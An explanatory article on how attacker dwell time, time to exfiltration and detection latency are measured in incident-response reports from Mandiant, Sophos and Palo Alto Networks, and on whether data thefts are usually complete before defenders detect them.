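# Attacker dwell time and whether data theft is detected before it is complete

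## The stages of a data theft and the times that are measured

Dwell time is the time an intruder spends in a computer network before anyone detects the intrusion. Incident responders, the specialists an organisation calls in after a break-in, reconstruct it from logs and other traces, and several security companies publish a yearly figure for the cases they have handled. Mandiant, a Google-owned incident-response firm, reports in its *M-Trends 2025 Report* (2025) that the typical dwell time in its cases fell from 416 days in 2011 to 11 days in 2024.

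A shorter stay helps the victim only if it ends before the intruder achieves their goal, which is often to copy data. Copying starts some time after the break-in, and how long it takes depends on the amount of data and the speed of the connection. An intruder detected after four days may therefore have copied all the data they wanted or none of it.

The theft of some kinds of data cannot be undone once it is complete. Model weights, for example, are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run the model without its developer. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, because it is on machines the developer does not control and the thief can duplicate it.

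### From first access to containment

MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the US government, keeps a public catalogue of intruders' behaviour called ATT&CK, which sorts their actions by aim. Five of its categories are the main stages of a data theft. During initial access, the intruder gets into the network, perhaps with a stolen password or through an unpatched flaw. During discovery, they find out what the network contains. During lateral movement, they move from the first machine to others, since the first often doesn't hold the data. During collection, they gather the data they want to steal, and during exfiltration, they copy it out of the victim's systems.

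Intrusions do not always follow this order. An intruder may repeat discovery after each move to another machine, and one whose first machine already holds the data they want can skip most of the stages. TechRadar's *CrowdStrike says attackers are moving through networks in under 30 minutes* mentions an intrusion in which exfiltration began four minutes after initial access.

The defender's work also has stages. *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines an event as anything observable on a computer system, such as a login. Security software raises alerts about events that look harmful. Analysts study those events and declare an incident if their findings meet criteria the organisation has set. The organisation then responds, which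 includes containing the incident, or preventing it from expanding, for example by quarantining malware or cutting the connection over which data is leaving. Unless the organisation has set its software to act automatically, a person must read an alert and act on it before the incident can be contained.

### The intervals

Each of the times in common use is the gap between two points in this sequence.

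**Breakout time** is the time from the first compromise to the intruder's first move to another machine. The best-known figure comes from the *2026 Global Threat Report*, the security company CrowdStrike's yearly report on attackers.

Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), which draws on more than 750 cases, defines **time to exfiltration** as the time from the first compromise to the first confirmed theft of data. Investigators confirm the theft later, so the victim may not have known about it at the time. The statistics exclude thefts that left no trace in the logs.

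**Transfer time** runs from when the first stolen byte leaves until the last byte the thief needs has left. It equals the size of the data divided by the rate at which it leaves.

**Detection latency** is the time from the start of the transfer until the defender recognises the theft. **Response latency** is the time from then until the transfer stops.

**Dwell time** is the time from the first compromise to its detection. Mandiant measures it in days and counts a compromise as detected whether the victim's own staff find it, an outsider such as the police or a security company reports it, or the attacker reveals it, for example with a ransom note.

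A **completed theft** is one in which the thief has received enough of the data to use it as intended. How much is enough depends on the data. Half of a customer database is still usable, but a model with half its weights missing does not work. The **detection rate per day**, which statisticians call the hazard rate, is the chance per day that somebody notices a theft still in progress. It suits thefts that last for days or weeks, where no single latency describes what the defender can expect. At a rate of 10% a day, a theft has a 90% chance of getting through its first day unnoticed and an 81% chance of getting through two.

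### A worked timeline

A bit is a single 0 or 1, and a byte is eight bits. People usually give file sizes in bytes and line speeds in bits per second, so confusing the two units makes the answer wrong by a factor of eight. A terabyte (TB) is a trillion bytes, or 8 trillion bits. A line of 1 gigabit per second carries a billion bits, or 125 million bytes, each second.

Suppose an intruder gets into a company's network on Monday at 09:00 and reaches a second machine at 09:29. Finding a 2 TB file and gaining access to it takes until Thursday. At 09:00 that day the file starts to leave over a line of 1 gigabit per second. The transfer time is

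2 TB ÷ 1 gigabit per second = 16 trillion bits ÷ 1 billion bits per second = 16,000 seconds,

which is just under 4 hours 27 minutes, so the last byte would leave at about 13:27. (This gives the thief the whole line and ignores the small share of traffic that goes on addressing and error-checking.) At 11:00 an alert goes off, and the security team understands at once what is happening. At 12:00 someone cuts the line.

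The breakout time is 29 minutes and the time to exfiltration is 72 hours. Detection latency is two hours and response latency is one hour. Dwell time, from Monday at 09:00 to Thursday at 11:00, is 74 hours. When the defender cuts the connection, the transfer has run for three hours and the attacker has taken 1.35 TB, about two thirds of the file. Of this, 0.9 TB left before the alert and 0.45 TB during the hour the defender took to respond. The defender still interrupted the theft, because detection and response together took less time than the full transfer would have.

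The 74 hours are the 72 before the theft plus the two it took to notice. The same sum works whenever detection follows the start of the theft:

dwell time = time to exfiltration + detection latency.

Dwell time does not include response latency. It would be 74 hours whether the team had cut the connection at 11:05, when the thief would have had 0.94 TB, or waited until 14:00, when the thief would have had the whole file.

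Dwell time also doesn't show how much of it passed before the theft began. If the transfer had instead started on Tuesday at 09:00, the last byte would have left that afternoon. An alert on Thursday at 11:00 would still give a dwell time of 74 hours, with 24 hours before the transfer started and 50 hours after. A defender who knew only the dwell time could not tell a theft caught halfway from one that had finished two days earlier.

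The equation does not always hold. If the alert had come on Wednesday, there would be no detection latency to add, and dwell time would be shorter than the time to exfiltration, if the theft went ahead at all. The equation also assumes that the team discovers the intruder and the theft at the same time. If the team found malware on Thursday at 11:00 but noticed the outgoing data only at 15:00, after the whole file had left, dwell time would be 74 hours and detection latency would be six hours.

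### Reading the published figures

Security companies summarize hundreds of cases with a single number, which may be a median, a quartile or a mean. The median is the middle case when the cases are ordered from shortest to longest. Quartiles divide the same ordered list into four equal parts, so a quarter of the cases lie at or below the first quartile. The mean, or ordinary average, is the total time divided by the number of cases, and a few very long intrusions can raise it a lot. Five intrusions of 1, 2, 3, 10 and 400 days have a median of 3 days and a mean of about 83 days.

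Palo Alto Networks reports a first quartile of 72 minutes and a median of two days for time to exfiltration in 2025. A quarter of the intruders were taking data within 72 minutes, but half needed two days or more, so the 72-minute figure alone describes only the fast end of the range.

Three more sources give figures that often appear beside these. Sophos (2025), a British security company, measured the time between exfiltration and detection in three types of attack. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) reports a "time to hand-off" for break-ins in which one criminal group gains access and passes it to another. IBM's yearly study of breach costs, summarised in SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), measures a "breach lifecycle" that continues through containment.

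| Figure | From | To | Kind of number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 seconds | First group's access | Second group's access | Median | Mandiant |
| 29 minutes | First access | First move to another machine | Average, criminal groups only | CrowdStrike |
| 72 minutes | First compromise | First confirmed theft | First quartile | Palo Alto Networks |
| 2 days | First compromise | First confirmed theft | Median | Palo Alto Networks |
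| 2.7 hours | Exfiltration | Detection | Median, three attack types | Sophos |
| 14 days | First compromise | Detection | Median | Mandiant |
| 247 days | Start of the breach | Containment | Mean | SecureWorld |

The two shortest times can both end before the intruder has found any data worth taking, so they are of little use for timing theft. *39 Seconds*, a blog post from the same company, Palo Alto Networks, describes the 72 minutes as the time from initial access to "full data theft", but the measurement stops at the first confirmed theft. The difference is small for a few thousand documents, which can be copied in seconds, but a thief who began copying the 2 TB file after 72 minutes would need almost four and a half more hours to finish.

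IBM's 247 days consist of 183 days to identify a breach and 64 to contain it. The 183-day figure is the closer of the two to dwell time, but it is a mean, so it is not comparable with Mandiant's median. The 64 days do not measure response latency, because containing a breach can involve many machines and accounts, and that work may continue long after someone has cut the connection that was carrying data out.

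Mandiant's 14 days also cannot be used directly in the equation for dwell time, because they cover every intrusion the firm investigated that year. According to SecurityWeek, only 40% of those intrusions involved data theft, and the rest have no time to exfiltration to subtract.

Sophos comes closest to publishing both terms of the equation together. For its three types of attack, the median time from the start of the attack to exfiltration was 72.98 hours, with a further 2.7 hours to detection, so the worked timeline above is typical by this measure. The following year's edition, *Nowhere, man* (2026), puts exfiltration 78.83 hours after the start of the attack and 1.87 hours before detection. These add up to 80.7 hours, or about 3.4 days, but the median dwell time in that edition is three days.

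Part of the mismatch may arise because the dwell-time median also includes attacks without theft. But even when all three medians cover the same thefts, the median time to exfiltration and the median detection latency need not add up to the median dwell time. For example, if three thefts had times to exfiltration of 10, 20 and 100 hours and detection latencies of 50, 1 and 2 hours, the medians would be 20 and 2 hours, which add up to 22. The dwell times would be 60, 21 and 102 hours, with a median of 60. The equation holds for each theft and for means over the same set of thefts.

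Sophos also does not say whether its time of exfiltration is when the copying started or when it ended. If it is the start, a 2 TB transfer at 1 gigabit per second would be about 42% complete when it was detected 1.87 hours later. If it is the end, the copying would have finished nearly two hours before detection.

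## What dwell time measures and why it has fallen

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) lists a median dwell time for every year since 2011. The median fell in every year but one until 2023, when it reached 10 days, and it has risen a little since. From 2015 on, the firm also separates intrusions that victims discovered themselves from those they learned about from someone else, sometimes the attacker.

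| Year | Median, all cases (days) | Victim found it (days) | Someone else told the victim (days) | Share that victims found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 | – | – | 6% |
| 2012 | 243 | – | – | 37% |
| 2013 | 229 | – | – | 33% |
| 2014 | 205 | – | – | 31% |
| 2015 | 146 | 56 | 320 | 47% |
| 2016 | 99 | 80 | 107 | 53% |
| 2017 | 101 | 57.5 | 186 | 62% |
| 2018 | 78 | 50.5 | 184 | 59% |
| 2019 | 56 | 30 | 141 | 47% |
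| 2020 | 24 | 12 | 73 | 59% |
| 2021 | 21 | 18 | 28 | 53% |
| 2022 | 16 | 13 | 19 | 37% |
| 2023 | 10 | 9 | 13 | 46% |
| 2024 | 11 | 10 | 11 | 43% |
| 2025 | 14 | 9 | 25 | 52% |

The years are approximate. The 2020 figure covers October 2019 to September 2020, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days*. The 2021 figure covers October 2020 to December 2021, according to *M-Trends 2022* by Mandiant's Jurgen Kutscher (2022). Mandiant assigns each case to the year of the investigation, not the year of the break-in, so at least half of the intrusions behind the 2011 figure began in 2010 or earlier.

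Investigators count dwell time from the earliest evidence of malicious activity they can find. In 2011 only 6% of victims found the intruder themselves, so the 416 days mostly measure how long outsiders took to notice the intrusion and warn the victim.

### Who detected the intrusions of 2025

Victims found 52% of the 2025 intrusions themselves, after a median of nine days. Outside parties warned the victim in another 34% of cases, after a median of 26 days. In the remaining 14% the victim heard from the attacker, usually in a ransom note, after a median of seven days.

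*M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives a 2024 dwell time of 26 days for victims notified by an outside party, the same as in 2025, and five days for those notified by the attacker, which rose to seven in 2025. It is hard to see how a two-day rise in one group could lift the combined median from 11 days to the table's 25, so the 26-day figures are the safer comparison.

Dwell times varied widely around the overall median of 14 days. About 42% of the intrusions were discovered within a week and another 20% within 30 days, but 12% lasted more than six months. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases of North Korean IT workers, who use false or stolen identities to get remote jobs at foreign companies and earn money for the regime. Several of these workers stayed for more than a year. They have legitimate accounts from the first day, and Mandiant found that most did the jobs they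 were hired for, so security teams have little to notice.

The longest dwell times, averaging 393 days, came from a campaign that used BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a program that lets an intruder send commands to a machine). A suspected Chinese espionage group installed it on network appliances that cannot run the monitoring software used on laptops and ordinary servers. The group then copied whole virtual machines, including ones that store login details, and used the stolen credentials to pose as system administrators. Kutscher (2026) adds in *M-Trends 2026* that such appliances have little storage, which leaves investigators with few traces to work from.

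Mandiant attributes the rise in the overall median from 11 days to 14 largely to espionage and North Korean IT workers. Espionage groups made up 16% of the groups it encountered in 2025, up from 8% the year before. If so, the median rose because the firm investigated more long intrusions, and defenders may not have become worse at detection. Some of the earlier fall could likewise have come from the firm investigating fewer long intrusions.

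### Why Sophos reports three days

Sophos reports a median of three days for almost the same period, November 2024 to October 2025. Its 661 cases come mainly from small organisations: 84% had fewer than 1,000 employees, and 56% had 250 or fewer. Manufacturers were the largest group, at about 20% of cases, while Mandiant's largest group was high-tech companies.

The two firms also get their cases in different ways. In 69% of the Sophos cases, the victim was already paying Sophos to monitor its network, and the median dwell time was two days. The other 31% called Sophos in after something had gone wrong, and their median was five days. Even five days is far below Mandiant's 14, so monitoring cannot be the only difference. The type of attacker probably also matters. A small manufacturer mostly faces criminals who want money within days, while a technology company or government agency also attracts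 spies who want to stay for months.

Sophos excluded cases whose details its staff could not clarify. This is a reasonable way to keep out bad data, but it could shorten the median dwell time if the longest intrusions have the poorest records.

The two companies' figures can differ this much without either being wrong, because each describes its own clients. A company's figure can therefore change when its clientele does. Sophos's median halved in the previous edition, from four days to two, which SecurityBrief UK attributes to the company's decision to include monitored clients. Victims who had called Sophos in still had a median of seven days that year, according to Black Hat Middle East and Africa's *Detection at dusk* (2025). A year later, their median had fallen to five days, but Sophos's overall median had risen from two days to three.

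Black Hat Middle East and Africa also reports dwell times from Unit 42, the incident-response arm of Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42's median fell from 26.5 days in 2021 to 13 in 2023 and seven in 2024. Mandiant's fell from 21 days to 11 between 2021 and 2024. Because the two companies have different clients, the decline is less likely to result from one company's mix of clients, but both could have seen the same change in how criminals operate.

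### What ransomware does to the median

Ransomware attackers encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them, which requires them to reveal the intrusion. They did so in 44% of the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, after a median of five days. That is how long the attackers took to prepare, and it would have been the same if the victims had no security staff. Victims who found the ransomware intruder themselves took a median of 12 days in 2025 and 29 days in 2024.

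An increase in ransomware can therefore lower the median without any improvement in detection. Suppose a firm investigates 100 intrusions in a year. Thirty are ransomware attacks with a dwell time of five days, and the other 70 last 60 days each, so the median is 60 days. The next year, 60 of the 100 are ransomware attacks, and the dwell time for each kind of intrusion is unchanged. The median falls by 92%, to five days, although nobody detected either kind of intrusion any sooner. The mean also falls, from 43.5 days to 27.

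The drop is so abrupt because the example has only two dwell times. The median stays at 60 days until ransomware reaches half of the cases, and then it collapses. Real dwell times are spread out, so a growing share of ransomware moves the real median more gradually. Ransomware has also never been close to half of Mandiant's cases in the years for which figures are available here:

| Year | Ransomware's share of cases | Median, ransomware (days) | Median, other cases (days) |
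|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 14% | – | – |
| 2020 | 25% | 5 | 45 |
| 2021 | – | 5 | 36 |
| 2022 | 18% | 9 | – |
| 2023 | 23% | 5 | – |
| 2024 | 21% | 6 | 8 to 30 |
| 2025 | 13% | 9 | 8 to 30 |

The shares for 2019 and 2020 come from Urgent Communications' *Global dwell time drops as ransomware attacks accelerate*, the 2020 medians from SecurityWeek, and the 2021 medians from Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises*. For 2024 and 2025, Mandiant gives the share of other cases in each range of dwell times, which puts the median between 8 and 30 days.

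Mandiant has acknowledged ransomware's effect on dwell time several times. When the median fell from 16 days to 10 in 2023, Google Cloud's *Mandiant's M-Trends Report Reveals New Insights from Frontline Cyber Investigations* (2024) called this a significant improvement in global cybersecurity, but said that a larger proportion of ransomware had probably driven it. A practitioner's commentary, Security Boulevard's *Reading the Mandiant M-Trends 2024* (2024), concluded sceptically that detection had improved because "the attacker helped a bit more".

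Mandiant's numbers can be used to check how much ransomware's growing share of intrusions contributed to the fall in dwell time. The overall median can't be broken down into contributions from each type of case, but the percentage of intrusions discovered within 30 days can, because it is the average of the percentages for ransomware and for all other intrusions, weighted by how common each is.

That share rose eight percentage points, from 58% in 2022 to 66% in 2023. Ransomware grew from 18% of cases to 23%, or by about five cases in every 100. Even if all five came to light within 30 days and none would have done so had they been another type of intrusion, they would have added only five points. The real effect was probably much smaller. In 2024, 75% of ransomware cases and 60% of other cases came to light within 30 days, and with a gap of that size, five extra ransomware cases add less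 than one point. So most of the rise in 2023 came from intrusions of the same type coming to light sooner. These included ransomware attacks, whose median dwell time fell from nine days to five, perhaps because the attackers were working faster.

Ransomware's growth had a larger effect in 2020, when the overall median dwell time fell from 56 days to 24. Mandiant called it the major factor in the increased share of cases discovered within 30 days, according to SoS-VO's *Global Attacker Dwell Time Drops to Just 24 Days*. That share rose 12 points, from 41% to about 53%, while ransomware's share of all cases rose 11 points.

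Suppose that every ransomware case came to light within 30 days, which gives the highest estimate of ransomware's effect. Of every 100 cases in 2019, 41 came to light that quickly, and 14 of these would have been ransomware. The other 27 came from the 86 cases without ransomware, a rate of 31%. Replacing 11 of those 86 cases with ransomware would bring about 7.6 more cases to light within 30 days. So ransomware could have been the largest single cause that year, but about four of the 12 points need another explanation.

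Ransomware explains even less of the fall over longer periods. The median dwell time had already fallen from 416 days to 56 by 2019, when only 14% of cases involved ransomware. Between 2020 and 2025, ransomware's share of cases fell by almost half, which should have raised the median, but it fell from 24 days to 14. The median for intrusions without ransomware fell from 45 days in 2020 to no more than 30 in 2025.

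The share of intrusions that came to light within a week also rose, from 15% of all cases in 2018 to about 41% of cases without ransomware in 2025. Attackers announced themselves in 10% of those 2025 cases, for instance to demand money for not publishing stolen data. Even if all of these announcements came within a week, 34% of the remaining cases also came to light in that time.

### Whether defenders have become faster

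In 2022, Kutscher cited a fall in median dwell time from 24 days to 21 as evidence that organisations were detecting attacks faster. In its announcement that year, as reported by Communications Today, Mandiant was more careful and attributed the fall to both better detection and the spread of ransomware.

More victims now find intruders without help, which is some evidence that detection has improved. Their share rose from 6% in 2011 to 62% in 2017, while median dwell time fell from 416 days to 101. The rise could explain part of the fall, since victims who find intruders themselves have usually done so sooner than outsiders would have. It does not explain the fall after 2017, because the share has fluctuated since then and never returned to 62%. In 2022 the share dropped from 53% to 37%, but the median still fell from 21 days to 16.

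The medians for intrusions that victims found themselves are better evidence because they exclude cases in which the attacker told the victim. They fell from 56 days in 2015 to nine in 2025, mostly between 2018 and 2020. The shorter dwell times among Sophos's monitored clients also suggest that monitoring helps, although companies that pay for it may differ from others in other ways.

But dwell time can also fall because intruders do something noticeable sooner. It includes the period in which they have done little that anyone could detect, and that period shortens when they hurry. Sophos measured the time to one such step, the first attempt to get into Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and logins in many company networks. The median time from the start of the attack to this attempt fell by 70% in a year, to 3.4 hours, while the time from the attempt to detection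 rose by 16%. Sophos attributes the low dwell time in its data to both attackers and defenders, and it expects attackers in a hurry to be easier to notice.

This evidence suggests that detection has improved since 2011, though by less than the fall in median dwell time from 416 days to 14 implies. Intrusions without ransomware are discovered much sooner than they used to be, even excluding the cases that attackers announced. Mandiant's medians do not separate the effect of better security from that of faster attackers, so it is unclear how much each contributed to the remaining change.

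A shorter dwell time may also not help the victim much. Google Cloud called the 2023 median of 10 days a big win for defenders, but noted that Mandiant's red teams, which clients hire to test their defenses by attacking them, need only five to seven days on average to reach their objectives. SecurityWeek pointed out that successful ransomware attacks had multiplied while dwell time was falling, and concluded that dwell time had no consistent relationship with the damage an intrusion does.

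### Intrusions missing from the figures

Dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that someone has discovered and investigated. Undiscovered intrusions are missing from the data, and they are likely to be longer than average because intruders who are hard to detect stay longer.

Even a modest number of undiscovered intrusions would raise the median noticeably. If there were another 20 undiscovered intrusions for every 100 that Mandiant investigated in 2025, all of them longer than the median, the middle of the 120 would lie between the 60th and 61st cases instead of the 50th and 51st. About 62 of Mandiant's 100 cases came to light within 30 days, so the median would probably be close to 30 days, about twice the published figure. The number 20 is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many intrusions go undiscovered.

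BRICKSTORM shows how this can distort a year's figure. An intrusion discovered in 2025 after 393 days must have begun by early December 2024, but it could not count towards the 2024 median of 11 days because nobody had found it yet. The figures for 2023 and 2024 may be low partly because some long intrusions were still hidden.

Missing records can also make a known intrusion look shorter than it was. Investigators reconstruct the first break-in from logs, which many organisations keep for only 90 days to save money. If an intruder entered 393 days ago and the oldest surviving trace is 90 days old, the recorded dwell time may be 90 days. Investigators can sometimes find older evidence on the machines, such as the date on a malicious file, but some intruders change those dates or delete their files. Even organisations that keep logs for 360 days would have no record of how the average BRICKSTORM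 intrusion began.

Some logs are deleted much sooner. Monitoring software on individual machines typically keeps detailed activity records for seven to 30 days, though it often keeps alerts for 180 days or more. Sophos found firewalls that by default kept logs for only seven days, and in some cases for only 24 hours. Missing logs were among the most common problems in its cases, and the number of cases where the organisation had not kept its logs long enough doubled in a year.

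Some of the fastest detections are also missing, which biases the figures in the other direction. An organisation that catches an intruder within an hour and locks them out may see no reason to hire an incident-response firm. The services a firm sells can change how many of these cases it sees. Sophos recently began offering its response team by the hour, which made small investigations affordable. It suspects this is why it saw four times as many attempts at business email compromise, in which a criminal takes over a work email account to commit fraud.

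If these gaps were the same every year, they would make each figure too high or too low but wouldn't change the trend. They could produce a fall in dwell time only if a growing share of long intrusions went undiscovered or couldn't be traced back to their start. That share may have grown, because espionage groups have moved to appliances that nobody monitors, but this is unlikely to explain a decline as large as the one since 2011.

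Undiscovered cases matter especially for data theft, because a thief who wants only a copy has no need to stay in the network or reveal the theft. Sophos's investigators often see intruders enter a network quietly, copy what they want and leave without contacting the victim. If the victim never notices, nobody investigates, and the theft is missing from the dwell-time figures.

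## What incident statistics say about the order of theft and detection

Investigators need to know when both the theft and the detection happened in a case to tell which came first. Sophos publishes the most direct figures on this, and in its cases the theft typically came two or three hours before detection.

### Sophos's two measurements

Sophos reports that, in its cases from November 2024 to October 2025, exfiltration took place 78.83 hours after the start of the attack and 1.87 hours before detection. Sophos' *It takes two* (2025) gives 72.98 hours and 2.7 hours for 2024. The two editions cover different kinds of case, so the changes don't necessarily mean that attackers became slightly slower and defenders slightly quicker. The 2024 figures are medians for ransomware, data theft and data extortion, in which the thief demands money not to publish the stolen data. The later figures cover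 all types of attack. They are probably medians too, since Sophos uses medians for most of its other timings, but it doesn't say so. The later edition also includes clients of Secureworks, a security company that Sophos bought in February 2025.

The 2024 medians are based on a fairly small number of thefts. Sophos confirmed data theft in 27% of its 413 cases that year, or about 110. The share rises to 36%, or about 150, if it includes suspected thefts and cases where the intruder had gathered data ready to send.

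The median time from exfiltration to detection is 2.7 hours, but what that implies about the order of events depends on how Sophos handled thefts that went ahead after someone had detected the attack. The times in those cases are negative. Sophos has kept negative times in another of its statistics. *It's Oh So Quiet (?)* (Shier and Gunn, 2024), its report on 2023 cases, gives times from the start of an attack to the first access to Active Directory. The lowest for 2022 is minus 208 days, because an intruder had gained access to that client's Active Directory long before the earliest other trace of the break-in.

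If Sophos treated exfiltration the same way, then in at least half of the thefts attackers took the data 2.7 hours or more before anyone noticed the attack, and detection came first in fewer than half. If Sophos excluded negative times, the median covers only thefts that came before detection and doesn't show how common they are.

Neither edition states the share of cases in which detection came first. A count of individual cases would answer the question better than a median. According to Sophos' *アクティブアドバーサリーレポート* (2026), a Japanese-language post about the latest edition, the company has published case data for 2022 to 2025 on GitHub. It also gives its data to Verizon for its annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*, so agreement between the two companies' reports would not be fully independent confirmation.

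### Attacks that defenders stopped before any theft

The median time from exfiltration to detection includes only cases in which the intruder stole data, so it excludes intruders whom defenders removed before any data left. Suppose 100 intruders set out to steal data and defenders stop 60 of them before they start copying. The other 40 succeed, and defenders detect them a median of 1.87 hours after exfiltration. The published figure would be 1.87 hours, and it could be the same if defenders had stopped none of the 100.

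Many of Sophos's cases may be early successes of this kind. "Network breaches", the company's term for intrusions that did not develop into ransomware or another named type of attack, made up 47% of its cases in 2024. They were 56% of cases among clients whose networks Sophos was already monitoring, compared with 27% among clients who called for help after something had gone wrong. Sophos thinks the difference arises because faster detection cuts ransomware attacks short.

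Data from earlier years give this some support. Shier and Gunn linked five of the 29 network breaches in 2023 to known ransomware groups. In *The Active Adversary Playbook 2022*, Shier (2022) thought a significant number of similar intrusions in 2021 would probably have become ransomware attacks if nobody had found them.

But investigators can fail to find evidence of a theft that did happen. They found no evidence of exfiltration in 21 of the 29 network breaches in 2023 (72%). By Shier and Gunn's percentages, logs were missing in about nine of those 21 cases, and the attacker had deleted them in about three more. Lost logs do not explain the lack of evidence in the other nine, which are roughly a third of all 29 breaches. Across all types of attack that year, investigators confirmed theft in 40% of cases, suspected it in 14%, could not tell in 42%, and could rule it out in very few.

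Some intruders also leave without data because they never wanted any. SecurityWeek reports that 40% of Mandiant's 2025 cases involved data theft. The other 60% can include criminals who wanted to sell access and North Korean workers who wanted a salary, so those cases can't all be counted as thefts that defenders prevented.

Most data thefts may therefore happen before the intrusion is detected, even if most intrusions involve no such theft. Even if every confirmed theft in Sophos's 2024 cases came before detection, this would have happened in only 27% of the intrusions it investigated.

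### When the attacker causes the detection

Ransomware attackers generally copy data before they encrypt the victim's files. Shier notes that the encryption often alerts the victim's IT staff to the attack. In those cases, the time from theft to detection is how long the attacker waited before encrypting.

Ransomware cases account for most of the confirmed thefts in Sophos's 2024 data. They made up 40% of the 413 cases, and Sophos confirmed a theft in 43% of the ransomware cases. That is about 70 of the 110 confirmed thefts.

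In 2025, attackers notified Mandiant's clients in 44% of ransomware cases. If they notified Sophos's clients in the same share of ransomware cases, they would have revealed about 30 of the 110 thefts. The number of detections that depended on the attacker could be higher, because some victims who found the attack themselves may have noticed it when their files would not open.

Sophos has also measured the time from theft to encryption, which helps show how much of the short gap is due to the attackers' schedule.

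| Year of cases | Measured from theft until | Time | Attacks covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Ransomware deployed | 44 hours | Ransomware |
| 2023 | Ransomware deployed | 14.4 hours | Ransomware |
| 2024 | Attack detected | 2.7 hours | Ransomware, data theft, extortion |
| 2025 | Attack detected | 1.87 hours | All types |

In 2024, the time from data theft to detection was less than a fifth of the time from theft to encryption in 2023. The two times would be about equal if only encryption revealed these attacks, which suggests that defenders noticed many of them before encryption began.

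This is weak evidence, though, because the attackers' wait had already fallen by two thirds between 2021 and 2023 and may have kept falling. The 2023 cases also came only from clients who had called in Sophos, while most of the 2024 cases came from clients it was monitoring.

The time of day is consistent with both explanations. In the 2025 cases, 79% of thefts took place outside office hours, only slightly more than expected by chance, since about 70% of the week falls outside 8am to 6pm, Monday to Friday. A company whose security staff go home at six would often not discover a night-time theft until the next morning. For the typical gap to be under two hours, something must often have alerted companies at night. It could have been a monitoring service, which 69% of these clients had, or the ransomware itself, since attackers deployed 88% of it outside office hours.

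Shier sees the hours between theft and encryption as a chance for defenders to stop the attack before it does its worst damage. This makes sense for a manufacturer that cannot operate without its files, but it doesn't help a victim who mainly worries that somebody else now has a copy. Shier and Gunn acknowledge this, writing that in a case of data theft or extortion "time has already run out".

Defenders can stop a ransomware attack and still have their data stolen. Sophos classified 12.71% of its cases in 2025 as data exfiltration, the highest share since its reports began. In some of these cases, ransomware groups had copied the data before defenders blocked the encryption.

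Attackers who steal data without encrypting anything give defenders less to notice. Encryption featured in 78% of the extortion cases that Palo Alto Networks investigated in 2025, down from 92% in 2024, while the share involving data theft hardly changed, at 57% in 2025 and 60% in 2024. The announcement of Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) describes extortion without encryption as faster, quieter and lacking the signals defenders used to rely on.

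Sophos similarly warns in *It takes two* that an intruder who logs in with a valid account and sends data out by a route the company normally uses may go undetected until they contact the victim, if they ever do. A spy has no reason to make contact, so the figure of 1.87 hours probably far underestimates how long a spy's theft would go unnoticed.

### How soon after the break-in the theft begins

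To prevent a theft altogether, defenders have to find the intruder before copying starts. Palo Alto Networks does not report when its clients detected their intruders, but it does report time to exfiltration, which is how long they had to do so. The median in 2025 was two days, compared with about three in Sophos's cases. The fastest quarter of incidents took 72 minutes or less, down from 285 minutes in 2024, and the share that reached exfiltration in under an hour rose from 19% to 22%.

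A defender who detected and removed every one of these intruders exactly 24 hours after the break-in would have been too late to stop at least a quarter of the thefts, but early enough to prevent at least half.

Palo Alto Networks describes the fall in the first quartile from 285 minutes to 72 as a fourfold increase in the speed of the fastest attacks, but a shift in a few cases could have produced it. In 2024, 19% of thefts began within an hour and 25% within 285 minutes, assuming that both figures describe the same cases, so only about 6% began between those times. At most six more thefts in every 100 had to begin within 72 minutes to bring the first quartile down to that level. The rise of three percentage points in the share that began within an hour is a better indication of how much changed.

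The company's selection of cases may also make thefts look faster or slower than they are in general. It investigates incidents serious enough for the client's own security team to ask for help, so it rarely sees an intruder whom that team removed within minutes. It also says it emphasised cases that reveal emerging trends, which for some topics meant using a smaller part of its data. If it did this for time to exfiltration, unusually fast thefts could be overrepresented.

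Thefts could also become faster than most on record. Palo Alto Networks used AI in a simulated attack and reached exfiltration in 25 minutes, although a simulation does not show how often real intruders are that fast.

### Why subtracting one median from another fails

Palo Alto Networks reports a median time to exfiltration of two days, and Mandiant reports a median dwell time of 14 days. The 12-day difference is not a reliable estimate of the time between a typical thief starting to copy data and being noticed, because the companies have different clients and more than half of the intrusions behind Mandiant's median involved no theft.

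The same subtraction can give the wrong order of events even within one company's data. When Sophos directly measured the gap between theft and detection in its 2024 cases, detection came 2.7 hours after the theft. But the median dwell time in those cases was two days and the median time to exfiltration was 3.04 days, and subtracting them suggests that defenders typically detected the attack about a day before the theft.

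The contradiction arises because the dwell-time median also includes many short intrusions in which the intruder stole nothing. Among the clients Sophos was monitoring, attacks without ransomware had a median dwell time of one day.

Using the same thefts for both medians would not solve the problem. Here are three invented ones, with all times in days since the break-in:

| Intrusion | Theft | Detection | Time from theft to detection |
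|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| B | 2 | 20 | 18 |
| C | 15 | 14 | −1 |
| **Median** | **2** | **14** | **0.1** |

The median time to theft is two days and the median time to detection is 14 days, as in the published figures, so the medians are 12 days apart. But the median time from theft to detection is 0.1 days, or 2.4 hours. The results differ because the middle case for theft is B and the middle case for detection is C, so subtracting one median from the other combines times from two different intrusions.

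The median gap of 2.4 hours is correct, but it describes only A well. The thief in B had 18 days before anyone noticed. In C, the defenders found the intruder a day before the theft and still failed to prevent it. Even when the median gap is short, as in Sophos's data, some thefts may go unnoticed for weeks, and defenders may have had a chance to stop others.

### Whether the copying had finished

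Copying probably started before anyone detected the attack in most of the thefts that Sophos could date. This holds whether Sophos's time of exfiltration marks the start or the end of the copying, because a theft that has ended must also have started. The evidence comes mostly from ransomware attacks on organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees. There is no equivalent measurement for espionage, but a median dwell time of 122 days in Mandiant's cases leaves a spy plenty of time to copy data before being detected.

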